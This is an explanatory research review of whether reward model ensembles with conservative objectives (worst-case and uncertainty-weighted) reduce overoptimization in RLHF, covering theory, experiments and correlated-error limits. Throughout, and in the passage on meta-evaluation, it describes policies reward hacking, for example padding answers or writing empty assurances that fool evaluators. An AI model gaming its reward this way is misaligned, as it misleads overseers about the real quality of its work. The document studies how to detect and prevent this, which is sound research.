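# Do reward model ensembles mitigate overoptimization? Coste et al.'s conservative objectives

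## Overoptimization, how it is measured, and the case for pessimism

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers collect comparisons between answers, fit a reward model that predicts which answer a person would prefer, and train the language model to score well with it. The reward model makes mistakes, and with enough training against it, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) proposes training several reward models and scoring a response cautiously where they disagree about it. The theory of learning from fixed data includes a proof that supports this kind of caution, but the proof holds only under a certain condition.

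### Training on preferences

RLHF starts from a pretrained language model and has three steps. First, in supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example answers so that it learns to follow instructions. Second, the model produces two or more responses to each of many prompts, human raters choose which they prefer, and developers fit the reward model to those choices. The reward model is usually also a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Third, an optimization algorithm adjusts the original language model, now called the policy, so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model.

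The fit rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into win probabilities. If r(x, a) is the score of response a to prompt x, then

P(a preferred to b) = exp r(x, a) / (exp r(x, a) + exp r(x, b))

The predicted probability P that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. A difference of 0 gives 50 percent, 1 gives 73 percent, and 2 gives 88 percent. Training minimizes the sum of −log P over all the rated pairs, which finds the parameters that make the raters' choices most probable. Adding the same number to every score does not change the fit, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. Several reward models therefore need a common zero before their scores can be compared or combined.

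Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimize against the result. It leaves the policy's weights alone, draws n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Researchers express how far this moves the output from the starting policy as a KL divergence: draw responses from the new policy, take the logarithm of the new probability over the old one, and average. The unit is the nat, and identical policies have a divergence of 0. For best-of-n the standard formula is

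KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from ranking the starting policy's responses by score, with q running from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single draw has density 1 over q, and the best of n draws has density n·q^(n−1). Averaging log(n·q^(n−1)) under the best-of-n density gives the formula. KL grows very slowly with the number of samples: it is 0.19 nats for two samples, about 5.9 for 1,000, and about 10 for 60,000.

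Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound, though much of the literature treats it as exact. The derivation assumes that the n responses are all different. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For long free-form text, where any one response is very improbable, the error is small.

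Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that does change the weights, in many small updates. Developers usually add a KL penalty to the score:

adjusted score = r(x, a) − β · log( π(a | x) / π₀(a | x) )

Here π is the current policy, π₀ the starting policy and β the weight of the penalty. The deduction, averaged over the policy's own responses, equals β times the KL divergence. The policy that maximizes this adjusted score gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(a | x) · exp(r(x, a)/β).

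### Why optimization finds the errors

That exponential magnifies the errors of an imperfect reward model. If a response's score is too high by e, its weight is too high by a factor of exp(e/β). With β at 0.1, an error of half a point multiplies the weight by 148. Best-of-n has the same bias, because the winner among many candidates is disproportionately likely to be a response whose score is too high.

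Suppose the proxy reward model, which the policy trains against, returns the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average, Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)) points of true reward. If the noise varies as much as the true reward does, half of the apparent gain is not real. This fraction is never negative, so noise of this kind makes progress slower than it looks but cannot make the responses worse on average.

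Gao and colleagues attribute an actual decline mostly to a different mechanism. As optimization proceeds, the policy produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, and patterns that held in the training data stop holding. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model learns that longer is always better, and a policy can keep gaining reward by lengthening its answers well after the extra text stops helping. They had seen policies do this in other experiments.

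### The gold-reward experiment

Measuring overoptimization with human labels is expensive because the effects are small and a curve needs many points, each requiring many labels. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which can score any number of responses cheaply, and treated its scores as the ground truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher gold score. They then trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels, optimized a policy against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

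The typical plot shows two curves over the square root of the KL divergence, d. The proxy score climbs throughout. The gold score climbs with it at first, flattens, peaks and comes down. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold curve with

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − γd)

PPO: gold reward = d(α − γ log d)

where α is the initial rate of gain and γ governs the decline. For best-of-n the peak sits at d = α/2γ, and at twice that distance, which is four times the KL, the whole gain is gone. They settled on the best-of-n formula using runs up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction for n = 60,000, which makes it more than a curve drawn through known points.

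Larger proxies and more preference data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did hardly better than chance. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at nearly the same KL, so policy size mattered less than one might think. PPO reached its peak gold score at a much higher KL than best-of-n, so KL values from the two methods are not directly comparable. The KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given KL, so it had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

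The setup leaves out one problem, the gap between what raters choose and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues also list correlation between reward models as a reason the results might not carry over to human raters, because gold and proxy models built from similar language models may have more in common with each other than either has with a person. The basic pattern does appear in practice. In lecture slides on RLHF, Lambert describes training runs that look healthy because the reward keeps rising, while scores on downstream tasks peak and then decline.

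How far one can safely optimize should depend on how much preference data the reward model has seen, and Gao and colleagues found no clean law for that. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they prove, no method can gain more than

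σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise the ceiling and risks overoptimization. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward followed √log M closely, with R² between 0.97 and 0.99 for noise-free labels and around 0.95 for noisy ones. For the smallest proxy plain log M fits practically as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slowness. And it is slow: going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 raises √log M by about 15 percent. Collecting more data is therefore a weak lever, which makes it attractive to use the existing data more carefully.

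### Pessimism

Researchers have worked on the same problem for longer in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm must learn from a fixed record of past actions and rewards, without trying anything new. RLHF is in much the same position once developers have fitted the reward model, since the comparisons stay fixed while the policy starts producing responses that nobody compared. An algorithm that can still experiment should be optimistic about uncertain options, because trying them produces information. An offline algorithm can't correct its estimates this way, so it should be pessimistic, which means lowering its estimates for uncertain options.

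Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, applied it to algorithms that learn a simulator from recorded data and then train a policy inside the simulator. Such a policy can exploit places where the simulator is wrong. They replaced the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s with

r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where u estimates the simulator's error at that point and λ is a constant. If u is at least as large as the true error everywhere, a policy's return in the penalized simulator is a lower bound on its return in reality, so whatever the policy achieves there it will at least match in the world.

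*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) uses a choice among simple options to illustrate what goes wrong without the penalty. Each option's value is estimated by the average of its recorded rewards. Averages based on few records are unreliable, and these are the ones that come out extremely high. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 1. One option is truly worth 0.5 and has 10,000 records, while a hundred others are worth 0 and have one record each. The highest of a hundred single draws is typically about 2.5, so picking the highest average almost always yields a worthless option. Subtracting four standard errors from every average leaves the good option at 0.46 and lowers the lucky one to about −1.5.

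Jin and colleagues proved a general guarantee for decisions over many steps. In RLHF, where one prompt gets one response, the argument takes a few lines. Let r be the true reward, r̂ the estimate, and u a function such that the error |r̂ − r| is at most u for every response. For any policy π, write R(π), R̂(π) and U(π) for the averages of r, r̂ and u over the responses that π produces. Let b be the best policy, with the highest R, and let c be the cautious policy, with the highest R̂ − U. Then

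R(c) ≥ R̂(c) − U(c) ≥ R̂(b) − U(b) ≥ R(b) − 2U(b)

The first and last steps use the bound on the error, and the middle step holds because c maximizes R̂ − U. So the cautious policy falls short of the best policy by at most twice the uncertainty averaged over the best policy's responses.

The same reasoning gives R(g) ≥ R(b) − U(b) − U(g) for a greedy policy g that simply maximizes R̂. Here U(g) is the uncertainty over the responses g picks. Nothing keeps it small, and optimization tends to make it large. The cautious policy's bound has no such term, so the reward model can be badly wrong about responses the best policy would never give without weakening the bound, provided u is large for those responses.

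One drawback of pessimism, as the overview *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, is that a cautious policy avoids poorly covered regions even where the true reward is high. Pessimism also has no effect when u is the same for every response, because subtracting it then changes no ranking, and c and g coincide.

Above all, u must bound the error. If r̂ − u still exceeds the true reward by some amount v for some responses, the possible loss grows by the average of v over c's own responses, and optimization steers c toward responses where v is large. In practice, ensemble disagreement usually stands in for u, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation estimates the error by heuristics. Disagreement measures how far the members' scores are from each other, which may be unrelated to how far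 they are from the true reward. If five reward models score a response 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 when it deserves 0, the variance is only 0.004 and the lowest score is 1.9. Coste and colleagues' two conservative rules, subtracting a multiple of the variance (UWO) and taking the lowest score (WCO), would therefore do little against such a shared error.

### Guarantees for preference data

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, derived a penalty for preference data that does satisfy the condition with high probability. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response. They consider all the weightings statistically compatible with the comparisons and score a policy by its lowest average reward under any of them. This score equals the ordinary estimate minus a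 penalty, which is large for combinations of features that few comparisons have tested. They also constructed a problem with four possible responses in which relying on the ordinary maximum-likelihood fit loses at least 0.1 in expected reward however much data there is. The pessimistic version's loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not be directly usable when the reward model is a neural network. They suggest keeping the policy close to its starting point instead, which gives the KL penalty a theoretical rationale. But the KL penalty is a crude form of pessimism, because it penalizes distance from the starting point whether or not the reward model is reliable at that distance. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty did no more than stop the run early.

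*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali et al., 2026) proves a guarantee for an ensemble version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The algorithm, PEPO, splits the comparisons into disjoint subsets, trains one policy on each, and weights each response by the policy least favourable to it. With high probability, its loss relative to any chosen policy shrinks as √(C/N), where N is the number of comparisons and C measures how poorly the data cover the chosen policy's responses. For plain DPO, the corresponding coefficient is the worst one over all policies, so the data would have to cover even responses that no good policy would give.

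The theorem holds for a finite table of prompts and responses, and its bound grows with the size of the table and exponentially with the range of the rewards. Its formula for the size of the ensemble gives 84 members for 1,000 prompts with 1,000 possible responses each and a 5 percent chance of failure. In the experiments on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, two or three members were enough to stop the decline that plain DPO showed after its first few epochs, and on two of the three models adding more made things worse because each member had less data to learn from. That is encouraging for the method, but the theorem does not explain why two members are enough. The proof also relies on a correction inside each member that depends on how often a given pair of responses appears in the data. Free-form text hardly ever repeats, and the practical version treats the correction as a setting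 to tune. PEPO's members learn from separate data, so Barla and colleagues can treat them as independent estimates of the true reward, whereas the reward models in Coste and colleagues' ensembles all learn from the same comparisons.

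## Coste et al.'s three objectives and their results

Coste and colleagues train k reward models on the same comparisons and merge their scores into one number, which best-of-n or PPO then maximizes. If R₁ to R_k are the members' scores for one response to one prompt, the three ways of merging them are

mean optimization: mean = (R₁ + … + R_k) / k

worst-case optimization (WCO): the lowest of R₁, …, R_k

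uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO): mean − λ · variance

where the variance is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean, and λ is a constant that sets how heavily disagreement counts.

Suppose five reward models score two responses, A and B. All five give A a decent score. B exploits a flaw in the fifth model and gets a high score from it, but the other four score B low.

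| Response | Members' scores | Mean | WCO | UWO, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 | 1.04 | 0.9 | 1.03 |
| B | 0.4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6, 4.2 | 1.20 | 0.3 | 0.07 |

One faulty member makes B win under the mean, which is why Coste and colleagues do not count mean optimization as conservative. WCO ignores the 4.2. UWO includes it in the average but subtracts a penalty for the spread it causes. The variance is 0.01 for A and 2.26 for B, so subtracting half the variance removes nearly all of B's average. Any λ above about 0.07 puts A first. But the right λ depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the variance.

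WCO and UWO also depend on the members sharing a zero point for each prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the minimum is meaningless without one. If one member scores every response to a prompt three points lower than the others do, WCO will usually return that member's ranking. The mean avoids this problem when the responses answer the same prompt, because a shift in one member's scores moves all their averages by the same amount.

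### How safe is the lowest score?

Coste and colleagues argue that WCO helps ensure there is no overoptimization as long as at least one ensemble member does not overestimate the true reward. This is partly right. If at least one member scores a response at or below its true reward, the lowest score must be too. That member can differ from one response to the next. If the condition holds for every response, the policy's true reward is never below its WCO score.

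That floor does not stop the true reward from falling. Suppose a very good response has a true reward of 2.0, but one member scores it at only 0.5, while a mediocre response has a true reward of 1.0 and a lowest score of 0.9. Neither WCO score is an overestimate. Yet moving the policy from the good response to the mediocre one raises the WCO score from 0.5 to 0.9 and halves the true reward, which is overoptimization by definition. WCO limits how far the policy can be overrated, but a low score from a single member can rule out a good response. Adding members makes it more likely that at least one gives a bad response the low score it deserves, but also that at least one underrates a good response. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that WCO's caution can reduce performance. In practice, WCO is attractive because it has no λ to tune.

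### One expression behind the three rules

The rules look like separate heuristics, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from a single expression. They treat the members' scores as a probability distribution over what a response is worth, each member counting equally. They then imagine an adversary who shifts probability toward the low scores to make the response look as bad as possible. The adversary pays a cost of b times the KL divergence between the shifted probabilities and the original ones. The adversary's best choice is to multiply the probability of each score r by exp(−r/b) and rescale, and the value of the response, cost included, is then

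−b · log E[exp(−r/b)]

where E is the average over the members.

If b is very large, the adversary cannot afford any shift and the value is the mean. As b approaches zero, shifting becomes free, all the probability moves to the lowest score, and the value is the WCO score. For b in between, one can expand the expression in powers of 1/b:

mean − variance/(2b) + (third central moment)/(6b²) − …

The third central moment is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is positive when the outliers lie above the mean. Stopping after the variance term gives UWO with λ = 1/(2b). For normally distributed scores, all later terms are zero and UWO is exact.

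Response B's scores are far from normal. With b = 1 (λ = 0.5), the adversary cuts the fifth member's probability from 20 percent to 0.6 percent, and the exact value is 0.66. UWO gives 0.07, which is lower than any member's score. No reweighting of the members could produce a value that low, as Hahami and colleagues observe of a similar case. The error comes from the terms UWO leaves out, of which the third term alone would add 0.84. Such an error can change a ranking. If all five members gave a response C a score of 0.2, UWO would rank C above B even though every member prefers B, while WCO and the exact expression would both rank B first. For A, whose scores are close together, UWO and the exact expression both give 1.03.

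Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles, because the later terms are even harder to estimate from a few scores. They calculate that with five members, the variance estimate already has a typical relative error of about 71 percent.

Hahami and colleagues also propose setting b equal to β, the weight of the KL penalty, so that λ needs no tuning. This does not match the settings that worked for Coste and colleagues, whose conservative PPO runs did best with a β of 0.01. At that β, the proposed λ would be 50, a hundred times the 0.5 they used, and B's UWO score would be about −112. The exact expression at b = 0.01 gives 0.32, almost the same as the WCO score. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that b and β may differ, and suggest that a freely tuned λ may be compensating for badly calibrated variances. Their derivation shows what each rule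 assumes about the scores, but not why a λ of 0.5 does well.

### The experiment

The design follows Gao and colleagues' gold-reward experiment, with open models and data. The policy is a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, an open suite of language models. The prompts come from *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator that Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built so that researchers could study RLHF without paying human raters. The simulator uses a set of 52,000 instructions with example answers. A 7-billion-parameter AlpacaFarm reward model, trained on human preferences, serves as the gold model.

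Coste and colleagues make proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters from three more Pythia models. They first fine-tune the policy and the proxies on 10,000 example answers. The policy then writes two responses to each prompt, and the gold model compares them. The proxies train for five passes on the comparisons for 46,000 prompts and correctly predict 60 to 75 percent of held-out comparisons.

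Gao and colleagues used noise-free labels. Coste and colleagues run everything both without noise and with a random 25 percent of the labels flipped, because human raters often disagree. This amount of noise is realistic, since two raters who each err independently on a quarter of the pairs would agree on 62.5 percent of them, and Dubois and colleagues measured 66 percent agreement between humans. Noise also affects whether overoptimization appears at all. When Dubois and colleagues simulated raters with a single GPT-4 prompt, it agreed with humans about as often as humans agree with each other, but it lacked their variability, and the results on overoptimization were qualitatively different. Dubois and colleagues therefore varied the simulated raters and flipped 25 percent of the labels too.

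An ensemble has five members unless stated otherwise. All five start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same comparisons, including those with flipped labels. They differ only in the random seed, which sets the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. Coste and colleagues chose not to give the members separate data because reward models trained on less data perform worse.

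For best-of-n, Coste et al. go up to n = 12,500, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many responses for 1,000 prompts took around 700 GPU hours. They reuse the same responses to estimate the results for smaller n. For PPO, which runs for 3,000 steps, they estimate the KL divergence as half the average squared log-ratio between the trained and initial policies. This estimate varies less than the direct one but is accurate only while the policies are close. The PPO plots extend to 150 on this measure, so their horizontal axis is only a rough measure of distance.

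### Best-of-n

With 44-million-parameter proxies and clean labels, all three objectives reach a final gold score about 30 percent higher than the average for single reward models. With noisy labels, the gain is about 75 percent, although Coste and colleagues report "up to 70%" in their abstract. The gold score under noise still peaks and then declines with mean optimization, but it does not decline with WCO or UWO up to 12,500 samples.

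The claim that the conservative rules practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-n rests mainly on the noisy runs, since Coste and colleagues found overoptimization difficult to observe without noise at the sample sizes they could test.

Part of the ensemble's value is that developers don't have to pick a single reward model. The best of the five might do as well as the ensemble, but validation loss, the usual check, does not reveal which one that is. In one set of runs, the reward model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. The average single model is therefore a reasonable baseline for the ensemble.

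### PPO

PPO is a harder test. Without a KL penalty, WCO and UWO finish ahead of the other methods but only reduce the decline in gold score. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminates the decline with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needs a weight of 0.2 to stop the decline, and it ends with a clearly lower gold score because so large a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. WCO and UWO match or beat the average single model at every penalty weight, and their lead is largest when the penalty is small. An ensemble can restrain the policy specifically where its members disagree, so a much weaker general penalty is enough.

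Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance between members during training. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold under mean optimization but only about 20 percent under UWO with λ = 0.1. With clean labels, it started much lower, nearly tripled under mean optimization and rose only a little under UWO. The growth under mean optimization shows that a policy maximizing the average drifts toward responses the members disagree on, as expected if it were exploiting individual members. The small increase under UWO is weaker evidence, because UWO penalizes variance directly. Variance would also stay low if the members shared the same errors, so only the gold score can show that the responses are better.

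One PPO experiment with noisy labels and the 0.01 KL penalty ran for 10,000 steps, and the ensembles' gold scores stayed stable. Coste and colleagues conclude that ensembles remove the need for early stopping and that performance seems to stay close to optimal however far one optimizes. That conclusion goes too far, because a fixed KL penalty defines a single best policy, and longer training moves the policy closer to it without adding pressure to go beyond it. The run shows that training stabilizes safely at this penalty. A stronger test would also lower the penalty.

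The other variations mostly support the main result. Going from three members to four helps noticeably, while a fifth adds little. Most reasonable values of λ work. The gains persist with 35 percent label noise and with different amounts of training data. They also persist when the proxy has 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy, though PPO then moves more slowly and the difference shows clearly only after 6,000 steps. Coste and colleagues present ensembles as a low-compute alternative to a larger reward model, since ensembles need no new pretraining. But the proxy sizes they tested are too far apart to compare the two options at equal compute, for instance five members of 44 million parameters against one model of 220 million.

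### Percentages and win rates

A 75 percent gain in a reward score is hard to interpret because the zero point is arbitrary. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is such a gain, but adding 1 to every score would reduce it to 21 percent without changing how any responses compare. Win rates avoid this problem. Coste and colleagues compared each ensemble's final responses with those of the five single reward models, prompt by prompt, and counted how often the gold model scored the ensemble's response higher. A win rate of 50 percent means no difference.

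| Optimization | Proxy size | Flipped labels | Mean | WCO | UWO, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 44M | none | 54.9% | 57.1% | 57.2% |
| Best-of-n | 7M | 25% | 57.7% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n | 44M | 25% | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n | 1.3B | 25% | 72.3% | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 44M | none | 58.1% | 59.4% | 60.2% |
| PPO | 7M | 25% | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| PPO | 44M | 25% | 60.2% | 62.2% | 63.0% |
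| PPO | 1.3B | 25% | 56.2% | 62.9% | 63.1% |

In the setting with the 75 percent gain, the ensemble's win rate is about 58 percent, so the single model's response is still better on roughly two prompts in five. The average gain could be large despite the modest win rate if the ensemble mostly helps by avoiding very bad responses on a minority of prompts.

The win rates also show how much of the benefit comes from using five models and how much from scoring conservatively. In best-of-n with noisy labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, averaging gets 57.8 percent, and the conservative rules add at most half a point. With the largest proxies, averaging beats WCO. Conservative scoring matters more in PPO. With the smallest proxies, averaging is hardly better than a single model, while UWO reaches 59 percent. With the largest, the conservative rules beat averaging by almost 7 points. The PPO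 gap is narrower with noisy labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, but it probably understates the difference, because averaging needed a KL penalty of 0.1 there, ten times the weight used for WCO and UWO. The PPO rates have standard deviations of around 3 points across the single models, so the ranking of UWO over WCO is uncertain.

In the sample responses, policies with higher gold scores repeated themselves less but still got facts wrong. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single reward model wrote a long paragraph repeating that the airport is a major hub. The policies trained with WCO and UWO avoided this repetition and named the right airport, but one placed it 43 miles away and the other about 70 miles east of the city. The responses selected by best-of-n with the same two objectives gave distances of 10.7 and 23.7 miles.

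### Limits of the design

Coste et al. used one instruction dataset and a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, and they call for replication with other datasets and larger models. They also judged quality with another reward model, the gold model. If the gold model overrates long or confident answers, a policy that learns to write them will appear to have improved.

The amount of label noise is realistic, but random errors are milder than the systematic ones human raters also make, such as favouring longer answers. If a random quarter of the labels is wrong, the best prediction for even an obvious pair is 75 percent, which corresponds to a score difference of about 1.1. The noise therefore shrinks the differences between responses without reversing their order, and enough data would average it out. With a finite training set, the damage probably depends partly on the seed, and averaging or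 caution across seeds can help with that part. All five members would learn a systematic error from the same labels, and no amount of data would remove it.

Finally, Coste and colleagues never retrain their reward models, so they leave open whether an ensemble would help as much if developers kept updating the reward models with comparisons of the policy's latest responses.

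## Why ensembles fail when their members share errors

In the earlier example, five reward models score a response that deserves 0 at 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1. Suppose they score another response, which deserves 1, accurately at 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. The worse response wins by one point under mean optimization, WCO and UWO. Increasing λ makes no difference, because both sets of scores have the same variance and UWO deducts the same amount from each response.

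### What averaging can remove

Most errors are probably partly shared. Suppose that J members each have errors with variance s², and that the errors of any two members have correlation c. The variance of the average error is the sum of J variances of s² and J(J − 1) covariances of c·s², divided by J²:

variance of the average error = s² · ( 1/J + (J − 1)c/J )

For five members with uncorrelated errors, the variance of the ensemble's mean is 0.2 s², a fifth of the variance of a single model. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.6 s². Each added member reduces the variance by less, and the variance never falls below c·s², where c is the correlation. J members reduce the variance as much as J/(1 + (J − 1)c) independent ones would. At a correlation of 0.5, five members are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to 2.

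Measured correlations between language models' errors are not much lower than that, even when the models come from different companies. Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate logically, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. On pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, it was 0.44. Mixing families barely helped, since errors were almost as correlated across families as within them. When all nine judges agreed on a sentence pair, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

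Using more accurate models does not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. The overlap was larger for more accurate models.

An average correlation can also understate how often all the members of an ensemble fail together. In Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 15 models in a pool failed together on about 3 percent of the items, far more than a standard statistical model predicts from their average correlation of 0.46. The figure rests on only 16 items, but it matters because optimization against an ensemble would favour the failures that all its members share.

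These studies tested language models on fixed questions, not reward models under optimization. The members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles are far more alike than nine models from seven families, so their errors are probably more correlated.

### What disagreement cannot show

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each member's error into a part that all members share and a part of its own. If the parts are independent, then

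variance of the average error = shared variance + own variance/J

expected disagreement = own variance · (J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the variance between the members' scores. The shared part does not appear in the second line, because it moves every score by the same amount. For five members, with the total error variance of each fixed at 1, the two quantities move in opposite directions:

| Correlation c | Variance of the average error | Expected disagreement |
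|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

So an ensemble whose members agree more may well be less accurate.

A more sophisticated statistic would not help, because the scores alone cannot separate a response's true quality from an error that all members share. Each score is the sum of the true quality and that member's error, so raising the assumed quality and lowering every assumed error by the same amount leaves the scores unchanged. Five scores near 2 are equally consistent with a response worth 2 that the members judge correctly and a response worth 0 that they all overrate. To tell these apart, developers need either information from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors behave.

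In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding answers that an evaluator model judged correct. Late in training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, as the policy learned to write empty assurances, such as that its answer was the only logical conclusion. Averaging the log-probabilities of four evaluators from different model families did not prevent the collapse, even though this average falls sharply if even one evaluator assigns a very low probability to the answer being correct. The policy found patterns that most of the evaluators accepted. Including the true answer in 10 percent of a single evaluator's prompts kept accuracy stable, and even 1 percent was nearly enough.

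Researchers can check answers to mathematics problems, but for open-ended writing they usually rely on another imperfect judge. If they measure the ensemble members' errors against that judge, its own errors enter every measurement and look exactly like errors the members share. Afrin and Shihab prove that two outside judges with independent errors would remove this distortion. But the two judges they compared correlated at only 0.42 on mathematics problems and at −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so it is unclear which, if either, researchers should trust for open-ended writing.

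### How search amplifies the remaining error

Let v be the variance of the average error. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, best-of-n overrates its winning response, on average, by at most

√( 2v · log n )

plus any constant offset for the prompt. The winner's true quality falls short of the best available response's by at most twice this amount. With s² = 1 and n = 12,500, the largest search Coste and colleagues ran, the bound on overrating is 4.3 points for a single model and 1.9 for five members with independent errors. At a correlation of 0.5, it is 3.4 for five members and 3.1 for an unlimited number.

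These are upper limits rather than predictions, and they assume that v describes the errors on the responses being searched. PPO keeps changing which responses the policy writes, and the bound is no longer guaranteed if the errors get worse on the new ones, which is typically why overoptimization occurs.

Afrin and Shihab also ran a test on grade-school mathematics problems. A 360-million-parameter model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five learned judges chose among them. Of the 120 test problems, 44 had at least one correct answer among the 32. The mean of the five judges' scores picked a correct answer for 12 problems, while the minimum and an uncertainty-penalized average each did so for 13. The single judge that had looked best beforehand picked a correct answer for 9. The ensemble scored 2.8 percentage points higher than the average single judge, with a 95 percent interval from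 0.3 to 5.8. A difference of one problem is too small to distinguish the conservative rules from the mean. The generator also got only 3 percent of its answers right, so the test is weak evidence about larger systems.

### One pretrained model or several

A year before Coste et al.'s paper, Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tried to save labelling effort by choosing the comparisons on which the members of a reward model ensemble disagreed most. They fine-tuned the members from one pretrained model on human comparisons of summaries, giving each a fresh final layer and a random half of the data. With 4,096 labels, choosing comparisons by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random.

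Gleave and Irving measured the members' errors against a reward model trained on all the data, which they treated as the source of truth. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and reached at most 0.36 with 42. They suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several. Although disagreement only weakly predicted error on ordinary summaries, it could still help in PPO, where Coste and colleagues saw the policy drift toward responses with high disagreement.

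To test the suggestion directly, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google pretrained T5, a language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five versions differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each version five times per task, again with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. A pretrain ensemble combines five reward models with different pretraining seeds, and a finetune ensemble combines five that share one.

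The experiments used three tasks. In TL;DR, the policy summarizes Reddit posts, and in Helpfulness, it continues a conversation as an assistant. The reward models for both learned from human comparisons. In XSum/NLI, the policy summarizes news articles, and the reward model is a classifier that judges whether the article supports the summary. Two automatic evaluators assessed the results. T5-XXL was a larger reward model fine-tuned on the same data as the smaller ones. PaLM 2 Large was a general language model that had not seen the preference data and was prompted to compare responses.

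The 25 largest reward models had similar accuracy on held-out TL;DR comparisons, averaging 71.4 percent with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, but their scores diverged on responses that one of them had selected. When a reward model was used to pick the best of 64 summaries, its own score rose by 2.21 points over a single draw. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by models with the same pretraining seed and 1.68 when scored by models with a different one. Reward models that share a pretrained model therefore tend to overrate the same responses, and a finetune ensemble, whose members all share one, cannot detect this part of the error.

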